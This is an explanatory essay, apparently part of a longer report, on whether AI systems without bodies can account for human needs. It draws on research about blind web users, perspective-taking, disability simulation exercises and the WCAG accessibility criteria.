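# Whether systems without human bodies and needs can reliably account for human needs

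## What does it mean to account for a need one does not have?

People often design things for needs they do not have. Sighted developers build websites that blind people use, and young engineers design bathrooms for old people. Researchers in accessibility and inclusive design have studied how well such designers meet these needs and what helps them improve. Their findings are also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These systems have no body, never go hungry and do not need company, but people ask them for meal plans, advice about pain and code for websites.

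A sighted developer might build the booking form on an airline's website with a calendar and find that it works when she clicks on a day. A blind customer uses the same form with a screen reader, software that reads a screen's content aloud or sends it to a braille display. *Adapting Online Customer Reviews for Blind Users* (2025) explains that this software turns the two-dimensional page into a one-dimensional list of headings, text, buttons and menus. The customer moves through that list by ear. If the developer gave the date field no name in the code, the customer may hear only "button". If the calendar responds only to a mouse, the customer cannot choose a date.

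*Barriers to Digital Inclusion 2* (Silverman, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2024) reports real cases of this kind from ten-day diaries of digital activities kept by 20 blind and low-vision adults in the United States. One woman could not access an airline's city and departure date fields on her computer or her phone. She phoned the airline, waited on hold for two hours and spent a third hour with an agent. She wrote that she could not have booked the flight if she had not had the day off work. Another participant, buying bus tickets, came across unlabelled buttons and pressed each one to find out what it did.

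### Needs and wants

A need is something a person would be harmed or excluded without, while a want is something they would merely like to have. *What's the difference between wants and needs?* (Smith, 2009) gives the example of a child who needs zinc but does not want it, because she has never heard of it. An adult may badly want an iPhone but come to no harm without one.

The iPhone example has aged, since people now widely call some things needs that they once called wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* lists internet access and central heating among them. The philosopher David Miller holds that a person is harmed when she cannot live a minimally decent life in her society, so what she needs depends partly on where and when she lives. People need food in every society, for example, and they also need literacy in societies where daily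 life depends on writing. Miller's view offers an answer to sceptics who conclude that a need is only a want that society has come to expect.

Brian Barry argued that every statement of need is short for "A needs X in order to Y", and that all the moral weight sits with Y. On this view, a blind customer's need for a date field with a name matters only as much as the flight it helps to book, which may be only for a holiday. One reply is that the field's name is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "satisfier", a particular means of meeting a need in a particular setting. The need behind it is to take part in ordinary life, which David Braybrooke tested by asking whether a person can still act as a citizen, parent, householder and worker. Even a routine form can matter by that test. One diarist in the study by Silverman and colleagues, a blind father, took his daughter to a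 trampoline park where his screen reader could not handle the digital waiver. The staff said they were too busy to help, and he had to tell her that they would not be playing there.

Needs fall roughly into three groups. Physical needs concern what a person can reach, lift, grip and perceive. Biological needs are for food, sleep, warmth and freedom from pain, and social needs are for belonging, respect, privacy and help. Philosophers' lists of needs span these groups. Braybrooke's, for example, includes food, water and rest along with companionship and social acceptance. An ordinary errand can also involve all three. A blind woman in the same diary study went to a clinic where patients checked in on a tablet. Nobody there knew how to turn on its screen reader, so she told the receptionist her date of birth and answered questions about her mental health within earshot of other patients. The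 tablet did not meet her physical needs, and the workaround took away her privacy, a social need. She was also there for blood tests, which often require fasting, so a long delay could have kept her from eating, a biological need.

### The four parts of accounting for a need

Accounting for a need means noticing it unprompted, describing it correctly, giving it due weight and checking that the design has met it. A system can fail at any one of these while doing the other three well.

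Suppose the developer of the booking form never thinks of blind customers. She pictures a default user, the person a designer assumes when nobody says who the user is, and that person can see. If a colleague had asked how a blind customer would pick a date, she would have known the answer, made time for the work and tested the result, but nobody asked. The definition includes the word "unprompted" because a designer who can answer any question about blindness will still build the wrong form if she needs someone else to raise the question.

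Or she thinks of blind customers at once but misjudges what they need. She spends a week adding a control that enlarges the text and confirms that it works. Customers with low vision may be grateful, but a blind customer still hears a field without a name. The American Foundation for the Blind reports a clearer case from telephone booking. A caller explained repeatedly that he was blind, but the agent did not work out what followed from this and kept asking him to look at particular items on the screen.

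Weighing fails when a team has test results showing that the calendar shuts blind customers out and knows how to fix it, but launches anyway because the fix would take two weeks. WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, suspects that this is common. It runs a yearly automated scan of the home pages of the top million websites. In the 2025 scan, 34.2% of form inputs lacked a proper label (WebAIM, 2025), and *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) gives the latest figure as one third. Detected errors of all kinds rose from 51 to 56.1 per page between the two scans. *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (WebAIM, 2026) argues that organisations too often rank accessibility below competing priorities, since proven fixes for the common errors are readily available. That is plausible, but a scan cannot confirm it, because it cannot show whether a developer forgot to label a field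 or decided not to.

A system can also give a need too much weight. James Griffin imagined scholars who would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment, although only the equipment met a need, and he thought it odd to overrule them. A designer who sent every blind customer to a special assistance line for their own good would make a similar mistake. The usual reply to this worry about paternalism is to give the people who have the need a say in how much it counts.

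The last step is checking the result. A developer may notice the need, describe it correctly, give it priority and add a name to every field, but never try the form with a screen reader. A blind traveller writing in UsableNet's *Digital Accessibility in Travel Is Not a Luxury* describes a flight search with two highlighted tabs for the start and end of the trip. The screen reader could not detect them, so the traveller could choose dates only after a sighted person had pressed each tab. A few minutes of testing with a screen reader would have exposed the fault. One test is not enough, because an update can make a website or app worse, as happened in seven of the diary entries that Silverman and colleagues analysed. Automated tools can help, but WebAIM itself warns that a page with no detected errors may still be inaccessible.

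### What "reliably" requires

In *Making a Hotel Reservation with a Screen Reader*, Taylor (2025), who is blind, describes booking a room at a small resort on his tablet. He expected unlabelled fields and broken date pickers, but it was one of his best online bookings in a while. One good booking does not show that hotel websites are reliable. Judging whether a designer or a system is reliable requires knowing how often it fails, for which people and in which situations, including rare ones. The failure rate must also be low enough for what is at stake.

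The diarists recorded 335 barriers in 1,608 digital activities, or about one for every five activities. But the rate was 12% for communications and 44% for kiosks. Communications made up almost half of the activities and pulled the average down, so the average is a poor guide to what a blind person will face at a kiosk. The study also recruited only people who used websites and apps every day, so it missed anyone whom bad design had already driven offline.

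Rare cases are even easier to miss. Suppose a form fails for everyone with a certain condition, which one user in a thousand has. This raises the form's overall error rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, and a test on 1,000 randomly chosen users has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of including nobody with the condition. The remedy is to look for such people deliberately and test enough of them. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 trials with such people, all without a failure.

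Few studies come close to that. In one for the American Foundation for the Blind, three blind testers tried to fill in job applications at 30 large companies while an engineer recorded all 90 sessions. Each tester used a different combination of screen reader and browser, and rated problems from low (easy to work around) to critical (unable to continue). This is the right kind of design because it varies the website and the software, and separates problems that are merely inconvenient from those that stop the user. However, all three testers were experienced, so their results cannot give the rate for someone who lost her sight last year.

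A rate matters even if things usually turn out well. Colton (2023) points out in *To Have a Need* that people need protection from harms that are only probable. They need seat belts and vaccinations even if, with luck, they would have been fine without them. By the same reasoning, a traveller who can't count on being able to rebook a cancelled flight at midnight has an unmet need even if her flight isn't cancelled.

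### Disability as a mismatch, and three approaches to design

Treating the form as the problem, rather than the customer's eyes, assumes a particular view of disability. An older view, the medical model, treats disability as a lasting trait of the person. The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* instead attributes disability to the interaction between people with impairments and the barriers around them. The Inclusive Design Research Centre (IDRC) in Toronto goes further and calls disability a mismatch between a person's needs and a design. IDRC's *Celebrating 25 Years* gives the example of a lecture available only as sound, where a blind student is less disabled than a student who barely speaks the language or has been up all night. The Inclusive Design Guide's *Disability as Mismatch* gives the example of a screen with poor contrast, which is hard to read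 both for a person with low vision and for anyone in direct sunlight.

The idea is attractive mainly because it makes the designer responsible. But it can obscure real differences between people's needs. Someone who can't read a screen in bright sun can move into the shade, while someone with low vision will have the same trouble with the next badly designed screen. Some needs also aren't mismatches with any design, since a person with chronic pain would still be in pain in a perfectly designed building.

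Accessibility is the degree to which disabled people can use a product, place or service. Silverman and colleagues set a demanding standard, requiring that disabled people get the same information and services as everyone else, with the same privacy, independence and ease of use. The woman who got her flight after three hours on the telephone did not have an accessible service by this standard. Web developers mostly work from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for accessible websites, published by W3C. The IDRC holds that nobody can tell whether something is accessible without knowing the user, the context and the goal. W3C's *Accessibility* treats accessibility as overlapping with general ease of use but stresses that its focus should stay on disabled people.

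*The Principles of Universal Design* (Connell, Jones and colleagues, 1997) defined universal design as design "usable by all people, to the greatest extent possible", without adaptation or specialised versions. The United Nations later adopted the definition. The seven principles are equitable use, flexibility, simplicity, perceptible information, tolerance for error, low physical effort, and enough size and space for any body. Most of these concern physical needs, but the guidelines for equitable use also require designs to provide equal privacy and avoid stigmatising any user. The definition includes the words "to the greatest extent possible" because people's needs can conflict. A person with low vision may need bright light in the same room where a person with light-sensitive eyes needs it dim.

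Inclusive design starts from the range of human difference rather than from an average user. IDRC's *What is inclusive design?* explains that software need not fit everyone with one arrangement, because it can offer each person a different one. The booking form could have a calendar, a plain field for typing the date and a telephone line at the same fare, and let the customer choose. Under inclusive design, people whom existing designs exclude should also join the team from the beginning and guide it, and the team should ask at every round who is still missing. The reason for including them is the value of lived experience, the knowledge a person has from having a condition or need, as opposed to knowledge about it.

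### What language models are, and what they lack

A language model is an AI system trained mainly on text to predict and produce language. Training software splits an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then adjusts the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train it further on example answers, people's ratings and other feedback until it can hold a conversation or write the code for a booking form. A vision-language model also takes images. One part of it converts an image into lists of numbers, which the model processes together with the tokens, so it can answer questions about a photograph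 or a screenshot.

In such systems, skill at one task is a poor guide to skill at another. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an international group of scientists judged in February 2026 that general-purpose models could excel in complex settings and still fail at counting objects or reasoning about physical space. Models have improved since then, which is another reason to state the model and date with any error rate.

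A language model lacks embodiment in two senses. It has no body that acts in the world, so it never has to reach for a high shelf or strain to read small print. It also has no internal states, such as thirst or fatigue, that it must regulate to stay alive. Its computers need electricity and cooling, but technicians provide these, and the model does not get thirsty when they run short. Nor does it depend on others for care or company as a child, a patient or a friend does.

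The sighted developer lacks one of her blind customer's needs but shares most of the rest. She has never had to find a date field by ear, but she has waited on hold, been worn out by a pointless task and disliked telling a stranger something private. She can reason from her own needs to the one she lacks. She also has needs that she does not feel at the moment. Philosophers call a need such as the need for sleep "dispositional" because a person has it in general, even on the morning after a good night. A language model has none of these needs, felt or dispositional. It has to work from the accounts it was trained on, written by millions of people who do have them and who described blindness, hunger, pain and loneliness in far more text than any developer could read in a lifetime.

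## How accurate are designers who imagine or simulate a need they lack?

A sighted developer who wants to know what blind customers need from her booking form can imagine being one of them. Psychologists call this perspective-taking, which means imagining oneself in another person's situation to infer what that person thinks or needs. She can also try the form blindfolded. This is a disability simulation, an exercise in which a non-disabled person temporarily imitates an impairment. Both methods cost almost nothing and tend to leave people feeling that they understand more, but that feeling is a poor guide to whether they do.

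### Imagining compared with asking

Most people expect perspective-taking to improve accuracy. When Eyal, Steffel and Epley described psychological tests to 336 online workers in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), about 68% predicted that people would score higher if they tried to imagine the other person's perspective.

The three psychologists' 25 experiments do not support this. In the first 15, participants judged strangers. They named the emotion in photographs of faces, eyes or postures, told real smiles from fake ones, or guessed who was lying. In the next nine, they mostly predicted what a romantic partner or someone they barely knew would think of particular activities, films, jokes or works of art. In each experiment, the psychologists told one group to imagine being the other person and gave a control group no such instruction.

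Across all 25 experiments, the imaginers did slightly worse than the control group. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen imaginer would beat a randomly chosen member of the control group about 44 times in 100. But only a few of the individual comparisons among strangers were statistically significant, and in the fake-smile tests, imagining significantly reduced accuracy in one experiment and significantly improved it in another. The evidence that imagining did not help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

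The last experiment also tested asking the other person directly. Eyal and her colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some took five minutes to write about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, while others took five minutes to ask their partner about the statements. Those who asked heard the answers in ordinary words and later had to convert them into numbers.

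| What the predictor did first | Exact predictions out of 20 | Exact predictions the predictor believed they had made |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined being the partner | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Random guessing would get about three answers right, so years of acquaintance and careful imagining improved on chance by roughly one answer. On a finer measure, the average distance between predicted and actual answers, the imaginers did significantly worse than people who used any strategy they liked.

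Every group overestimated its score (right-hand column), and on average people believed they had made more than twice as many exact predictions as they had. People who had just heard the answers were hardly more confident than people who had made answers up. A designer therefore can't judge whether she has understood a customer by how sure she feels.

Asking also has limits, because those who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The researchers had chosen unrelated statements, though, and real needs are more closely related. A developer who learns how a blind customer handles a date field will probably make a better guess about the seat map, but she will still know little about what a deaf customer needs from the telephone line.

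Opinions about consumer matters are also not needs. The task already required everyone in these experiments, including the control groups, to think about the other person. The experiments therefore test whether imagining helps people describe someone correctly, but not whether it helps them notice someone they would otherwise have forgotten. Eyal and colleagues suggest that it might, for example by leading a politician to consult what he already knows about citizens' views before proposing a policy, without making that knowledge more accurate.

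The usual explanation for poor perspective-taking is that people start from their own reaction and adjust it for the other person, but stop adjusting too soon, especially when they are rushed or distracted. Some of the experiments tested for this with a story about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister then moves it to a red one. Participants, who know where the violin is, rate the chance that Vicki will look in the red container first. The higher their rating, the more their own knowledge is distorting their judgment of what she knows. Imagining being Vicki reduced this error.

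But too little adjustment can't be the full explanation, since people who relied less on their own view did not become more accurate in general. To improve on her own view, someone needs better information about the other person, and imagination draws only on what she already believes. In a 1987 study by Hoch, married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their partner agreed with them. The developer can make the same mistake. Suppose a blind customer wants to book a flight quickly and alone, just as she would. If she decides that, because he is blind, he would rather have an agent book it for him, she becomes less egocentric but also less accurate. A similar doubt applies to the persona prompt, which tells a language model to answer as a described person, because it also adds almost no new information about that person.

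### How outsiders rate disabled people's lives

For *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Among those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this a paradox because most outside observers would consider such lives undesirable.

*Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 714 practising physicians in the United States, who might seem the outsiders most likely to understand life with a disability. Of these, 82.4% said the overall quality of life of people with significant disability is "a little worse" or "a lot worse" than that of people without disability.

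These two figures contradict each other less than they seem to, because the interviewees rated their own lives, while the physicians compared two groups. Most members of a group can report a good life even if the group's average is lower than other people's, and there is evidence that disabled people's average is lower. *Health and Socio-Demographic Factors Affecting Happiness Among Korean Adults* (2025) describes disabled people's happiness and life satisfaction as significantly below those of non-disabled people. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* (2024) cites research in which well-being fell after people became disabled, for some of them in the long term. A physician who ticked "a little worse" may have been right about the average.

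The better evidence that outsiders misjudge life with a disability comes from research on how they form their judgments. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, a paper about patients who are aware but cannot show it by moving, reviews this research. Healthy people who imagine a disability concentrate on the parts of life that would change and forget the parts that would not, which is called the focusing illusion. They also underestimate how far people adapt. According to the paper, some self-reports do reflect a different use of the rating scale, with disabled people calling a life "very good" that others would call fair, but this cannot be the main reason for the gap between their ratings and those of outsiders.

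This is the same error of starting from oneself. A physician who can walk imagines her present life without walking, rather than a life that someone has spent ten years arranging around a wheelchair. Acquaintance alone does not seem to correct the error, since physicians meet many disabled people and 36.2% of those in the survey reported a significant disability of their own or in their family. The kind of acquaintance may matter. The psychologist Arielle Silverman, who is blind, argues that contact changes attitudes best when both people have equal standing. Physicians and patients do not have equal standing in a consultation.

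The danger is that a designer will give a need too little weight. If she believes that blindness ruins a person's life anyway, she may see one more unusable form as a small addition to the damage. Iezzoni and colleagues did not link physicians' answers to the care they gave, so it is an open question whether physicians' beliefs affect their decisions in a similar way. But only 40.7% of the physicians were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care as other patients.

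### Why having a body is not enough

Most physicians have never been paralysed, but all of them have been hungry and in pain. If people misjudged a state only because they had never experienced it, they should judge hunger and pain well.

*The Perils of Playing Blind* (Silverman, 2015) describes two experiments by Nordgren and colleagues. In the first, from 2007, participants watched a video of a man wolfing down cheeseburgers and judged him less harshly when they were hungry themselves. In the second, from 2011, participants who had felt brief bursts of pain opposed torture more strongly. The participants who were not hungry or in pain also had bodies, and those who judged the man more harshly had been hungry many times before.

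Neither experiment had a correct answer to score people against, so hungry people may be too lenient about cheeseburgers. But if the same behaviour looks greedy after lunch and understandable before it, the person judging is not drawing on stable knowledge of hunger. Psychologists call this a hot–cold empathy gap, the difficulty of judging a strong bodily state while in a calm one. It matters for ordinary planning because people usually plan in calm states, when they apparently cannot summon the experience of a need at will. Someone who has just had breakfast sets the timetable for a training day, and someone free of pain decides how many chairs a waiting room needs.

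### What half an hour in a blindfold teaches

If a person's current state shapes her judgement so strongly, one remedy is to put her in the other person's state, and sometimes this works. Eyal and her colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and others in which participants guessed how someone felt about a series of emotional pictures. They were far more accurate when they looked at the pictures themselves than when they watched a video of the person's face. Sharing someone's situation can therefore be very informative, provided it really is the same situation.

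A blindfold does not put a sighted person in a blind person's situation. *Stumbling in Their Shoes* (Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven, 2015) reports two experiments in which sighted college students wore blindfolds for about half an hour while they sorted coins, found their way around the psychology building and poured water. The water pitcher had a closed spout, which the students had to discover and open before they could fill a glass (Lock, *When walking a mile in their shoes hurts, doesn't help*, 2015). Other students did the same tasks without blindfolds, watched videos of the simulation or only heard it described. Afterwards, all the students estimated how well the average blind person could work as a chef or a schoolteacher, live independently and walk around downtown, compared with the average sighted person.

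In both experiments, the blindfolded students gave blind people lower ratings than the other students did, by 0.55 and 0.38 standard deviations. Across both experiments, 52% of the blindfolded students thought the average blind person less able to live independently in a house or apartment, compared with 32% of the other students. These figures compare the two groups of students with each other, not with blind people's real abilities, so they don't show how far off either group was. But the blindfolded students treated half an hour of spilling water as evidence of how a blind teacher runs a classroom, though it gave them no information about that.

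Silverman explains the result by noting that a short simulation reproduces only the first moments of sudden blindness, before a person has learned any way of doing things without sight. People who have been blind for years have techniques for pouring water and crossing a city, and people blind from birth never had those first moments. The simulation does not show that people adapt, and it seems to persuade participants that they don't. When the students drew graphs of how they would cope if they became blind, the blindfolded ones predicted a slower and less complete recovery. A few said "thank God I'm not blind" as they took the blindfold off. The blindfolded students were still judging blindness from their own experience, which the simulation had made more vivid.

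A short simulation also hides much of what designers are responsible for. Silverman told Lock that a lot of the disability she experiences comes from things like badly designed websites, not from being unable to see. Someone pouring water in a blindfold doesn't encounter those websites. The exercise suggests that blindness is the problem, and a developer who believes this has less reason to examine her code.

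Simulation can also lead people to give help that isn't needed. Silverman retells a case from 1978 in which a preschool aide tried out a wheelchair to better understand a pupil with cerebral palsy. Afterwards she began to push his wheelchair and do other things he had already shown he could do alone.

In *Crip For A Day*, Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017) found similar effects with other impairments. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 60 undergraduates to simulate dyslexia by reading text written backwards, a hearing impairment by trying to lip-read with earplugs in, or a mobility impairment by collecting their lunch in a wheelchair. In the second, 50 undergraduates each simulated low vision, hearing impairment and dyslexia in a laboratory. Some participants in each experiment had disabilities.

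After both experiments the students felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless than before. They also felt warmer towards disabled people, as organisers of such exercises usually hope. But after the laboratory simulations they expressed more pity and more discomfort about interacting with disabled people, and they were no more willing to interview disabled students for a project on campus accessibility. Silverman (2017), in *Disability Simulations*, notes that students also agreed more with statements such as "I am grateful that I don't have such a burden". The students were compared with their own earlier answers, not with a group that did no simulation, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the blindfold experiments. The added discomfort still matters for design, because a designer who would rather not talk to disabled people loses the method that worked best for the couples.

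Other studies found some benefits from simulation. In a 1972 experiment by Clore and Jeffery, students who had spent 25 minutes crossing their campus in a wheelchair were more likely than others to volunteer to help a disabled person four months later. *Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs* (Ma and Mak, 2022) pooled 12 studies of exercises with wheelchairs and similar aids. Participants' views on social inclusion improved slightly (by 0.24 standard deviations in five studies), and their stereotypes had weakened at a later follow-up (by 0.57 standard deviations in three studies). Fear and anxiety also rose, apparently by a large amount, but that estimate comes from only two studies and is compatible with anything from a trivial effect to an enormous one. The evidence was inconclusive on whether participants became more inclined to promote inclusion.

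### Practice instead of shock

If skill is what's missing, an exercise that teaches it should have a different effect. Silverman, Pitonyak and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Instilling positive beliefs about disabilities* with 32 students who had just begun training as occupational or physical therapists. They randomly assigned some to learn simple tasks while simulating paralysis of the legs or one side of the body. These students learned to move from a chair into a wheelchair and cross the room, and to make a sandwich with their non-dominant hand and some assistive aids. The rest watched videos of other people doing tasks with these impairments.

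Before and after, all the students estimated how people with such paralysis rate their own health and life satisfaction, and how often they are depressed. Those who had practised raised their estimates of health and lowered their estimates of depression. The videos did not change the estimates. The more optimistic estimates are more accurate only if the students were too pessimistic at first. Research on the focusing illusion makes that likely, but the reported result is a change in the estimates, not a comparison with what paralysed people said.

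Silverman and her colleagues gave therapy students tasks that beginners could manage, and the students concluded that paralysed people cope well. Students in the blindfold experiments had hard tasks and little instruction, and they concluded that blind people cope badly. Both groups generalised from a short experience that somebody else had arranged. The therapy students probably ended up closer to the truth, but that was because the person who designed their exercise already knew something about living with disability, not because simulation had revealed it.

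This is a good argument for letting disabled people design the exercise. *12 Tips for Including Disability Awareness within Undergraduate Medical Education Curricula* (2024) describes an exercise in which medical students wheel themselves through their own building beside people who use wheelchairs every day. The wheelchair users point out which parts of the building, pavements and parking comply with the law, and answer questions. The students learn about the building as well as about themselves. Ma and Mak found no significant difference in the effect on stereotypes between programmes with and without disabled facilitators, but with only 12 studies they could easily have missed one.

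Sighted people can also learn to get around well without sight. Candidates for one American qualification in teaching blind people to travel must complete at least 400 hours of training under a blindfold, much of it alongside blind students. Silverman thought this training promising but noted in 2015 that nobody had measured its effects on attitudes. An airline would not fund that much training for the developer of a booking form.

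### From better attitudes to better designs

Almost all of these researchers measured attitudes, meaning how people feel about disabled people and what they believe disabled people can do. Designers, however, need to find the right requirements and then meet them. Pity and low expectations are bad signs, but a designer full of pity might still do both very well.

Raviselvam, Al-Megren and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation Tools for Inclusive Design Solutions*, came closer by counting ideas. In their earlier work on medical devices, people in blindfolds noticed needs they would otherwise have missed, but seldom saw that meeting those needs could also help people who were not blind. They wanted to know whether a more ordinary reason for not hearing would lead to broader ideas. At a workshop in Chennai, 33 participants acted out a scene in a noisy railway station and tried to catch announcements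 about their trains. In one round they wore earplugs and noise-cancelling headgear, and the instructions asked them to design an announcement system for a passenger with a hearing impairment. In the other they listened to music on their own earphones, and the instructions described a passenger doing the same. After each ten-minute round, they had 15 minutes to write down ideas. About half the participants began with the earphones.

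The researchers classed an idea, such as a central display board, as inclusive if it would serve deaf passengers and everyone else. An assistive idea, such as free hearing aids, would serve only passengers with hearing impairments. An excluding idea, such as automatically lowering the volume of the music, would not help those passengers. The researchers concluded that earphones led to more inclusive designs, especially among people who used them first.

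Their counts only partly support that conclusion. With both orders combined, 26 of the 40 ideas that followed the earphones were inclusive, as were 31 of the 48 that followed the headgear, or 65% in each case. But the headgear also led to 13 assistive ideas and one excluding idea, while the earphones led to four assistive ideas and six excluding ones. After thinking about music listeners, who can take out their earphones, people sometimes solved the problem for them but not for deaf passengers.

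The study had no group that designed without a simulation, and according to the paper, it was too small for rigorous statistics. The instructions also told participants that the passenger might not hear the announcement. Most people would think of a display board after reading that, with or without earplugs. Testing whether simulation helps designers find needs that nobody has pointed out to them would take a different experiment.

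*I feel for you! The effect of empathy exercises on accessibility awareness* (2024) reports something closer to that. Students preparing for careers in design and development first evaluated some websites, which they liked, and did not consider accessibility problems. Then they tried to use the websites with only a keyboard, as some people with motor impairments do, and with a screen reader. Their opinions of the websites changed significantly, and they became more aware of accessibility. Unlike the students pouring water, they could easily blame something other than the impairment, the website. That may be why the exercise worked, and the study is the best evidence here that a simulation can help people notice accessibility problems. It does not show that the students could tell which faults would stop an experienced screen-reader user, which testing by blind people is better suited to establish.

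None of these experiments followed the ideas into a finished design. A proper test would randomly assign design teams to do a simulation, talk with disabled people or do neither, then have disabled people use the results and count how often each design failed them. Until someone runs that test, the claim that simulation leads to better products rests on the hope that attitudes or awareness will carry through to the end of a project. The results on willingness to help with accessibility are not encouraging.

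### The case against empathy, and a use for the goggles

Some critics think inaccuracy is only part of the problem. Bennett and Rosner (2019), in *The Promise of Empathy*, argue that exercises meant to bring disabled people into design can exclude them further. Once a designer feels that she has experienced what a blind customer experiences, she has less reason to invite the customer. *DM-GY 6053 R9 The Promise of Empathy*, a summary from a New York University design course, describes the paper's alternative as communicating and coordinating with disabled people instead of mimicking them. The experiment with the couples supports this criticism, because the imaginers felt about as sure of their answers as the people who had asked, so a designer who imagines a need wrongly may not realize that she should have asked.

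Empathy can also change who gets the credit for a design. *Biographical Prototypes* (Bennett, Peil and Rosner, 2019) quotes a woman with arthritis who helped conceive a well-known range of comfortable kitchen tools. In the usual story, her kind and brilliant husband made them for her. "I will probably go down in history as having arthritis," she says, and not as having had the idea. The story presents her as a person with a need rather than as a designer, and other designers learn from it to treat disabled people as a source of problems and to come up with the solutions themselves.

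Teachers who use simulations can reply that they never expected the exercise to reproduce a disabled person's life. Nursing educators interviewed for *Better a one-dimensional image than no image at all* (2026) called simulations approximations that were "better than nothing" for getting students to reflect. Simulations are a reasonable way to start a conversation, but the blindfold experiments suggest that they are worse than nothing for learning what blind people can do, since students who had merely heard about the exercise gave blind people higher ratings. Another easy option is to teach from a selection of disabled people's own public social media posts, as *Building "Design Empathy" among HCI Students for People with Disabilities* (Motahar, Brown and colleagues, 2023) proposes. Students can't question a post, but at least someone with the disability wrote it.

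Simulators are easier to defend as measuring instruments than as a way to gain empathy. Suppose a designer puts on glasses that reduce the sharpness of her sight by a known amount, and she can no longer read the pale grey label on a button. People whose sight is at least that blurred probably can't read it either, and she can use population data on eyesight to estimate how many customers the label excludes. Her lack of practice at living with low vision matters much less here, because she is testing the label's contrast and size rather than imagining how those customers feel or how well they live.

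*Designer Requirements for Visual Capability Loss Simulator Tools* (Cornish, Goodman-Deane and Clarkson, 2014) reports interviews with 15 designers from five disciplines, who also tried a pair of simulation glasses. Industrial and engineering designers wanted a quick, rough tool at the start of a project, mainly to make clients see the problem, and a calibrated one later to calculate how many people a design would exclude and to satisfy regulators. An engineer said the later tool would have to allow for lighting and different kinds of impairment before anyone could trust its results. A graphic designer said clients would take notice if she could tell them that a fifth of their customers could not read the type. Another designer expected people to use the glasses for a couple of months, then put them away and forget about them. The interviews were about what designers wanted, so they do not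 show that the glasses improve anything.

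## How far do written accessibility standards make up for missing experience?

The developer of the booking form does not have to imagine being blind if someone has already written down what blind customers need from a form. WCAG, the web accessibility standard, records such needs. Blind people run into a problem, specialists turn it into a rule, and a developer who has never met a blind person can follow the rule. Nobody at the airline even has to think of asking how a blind customer would pick a date, because the standard already has an entry about form fields. Since WCAG is a text, a language model can learn it too.

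W3C published the first version of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) in 1999, with 65 checkpoints. WCAG 2.0 followed in 2008 and is based on four principles, that content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Each principle is divided into guidelines, and each guideline has success criteria that a tester can judge to be true or false of a page. Every criterion belongs to level A, AA or AAA, and a website conforms at level AA if it meets all the A and AA criteria. The current version, WCAG 2.2, became an international standard in October 2025, according to W3C's *WCAG 2.2 Approved as an ISO Standard* (2025). The European standard for the European Accessibility Act uses WCAG, according to a W3C press release by van der Hiel, so many companies have a legal reason to follow it.

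### From a customer's problem to a line of code

Suppose an airline lists twelve flights in a table, and each row ends with a link that reads "Select". A sighted customer can look along the row to see which flight the link is for. A blind customer who asks her screen reader for a list of the page's links hears "Select" twelve times.

WCAG deals with this in criterion 2.4.4. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.4.4 Link Purpose (In Context) (Level A)* gives the goal as "Users understand what each link will do." The criterion itself is narrower. It requires that a user can work out each link's purpose from its text, or from the text together with context that software can find, unless the purpose would be unclear to everyone. (The exception lets a game offer doors 1, 2 and 3 without revealing what is behind them.)

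The customer wanted a list of links that she could use, but a link labelled "Select" meets the criterion as long as the flight's details are in the same sentence, paragraph, list item or table cell, or in the table's header cells. To find out which flight a link belongs to, she has to go to the link and ask her screen reader for the context. W3C recommends link text that makes sense by itself, and a stricter criterion, 2.4.9, requires it, but that criterion is at level AAA, which very few websites reach.

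Next, the developer has to turn the rule into code. She can include the flight in the link's text, mark the first cell of each row as a header, or add a longer name that only software reads, such as `aria-label="Select 9:40 flight to Denver"`. W3C lists techniques like these as "sufficient", meaning that its working group judges them enough to meet the criterion. The label doesn't mean that blind people have tried them and found them enough. W3C also warns that putting the context after the link can confuse people who listen to a page in order, but such a page still passes.

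The last step is an automated test. A program can easily detect whether a link contains any text, and it can search for familiar vague phrases. WebAIM's 2025 scan found links such as "click here" or "more" on 13.7% of home pages. The goal was for users to understand the link, but for a label like "Flex Plus", the test only confirms that text is present. It cannot determine whether the label means anything to someone choosing a fare.

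The date field shows another kind of loss, because WCAG splits one need among several criteria. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.2 Labels or Instructions (Level A)* explains that 3.3.2 requires a label that everyone can perceive, 1.3.1 requires the code to connect the label to the field, 4.1.2 requires a name that software can read, and 2.4.6 requires the label to be clear. A developer who prints "Departure" above the field meets 3.3.2 even if the code doesn't connect the word to the field for screen readers. If she gives the field a name that only screen readers can find, she meets 4.1.2 but fails 3.3.2. Separate criteria help her locate a fault, but she could meet one and believe that she has dealt with labels.

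### What 32 blind people ran into

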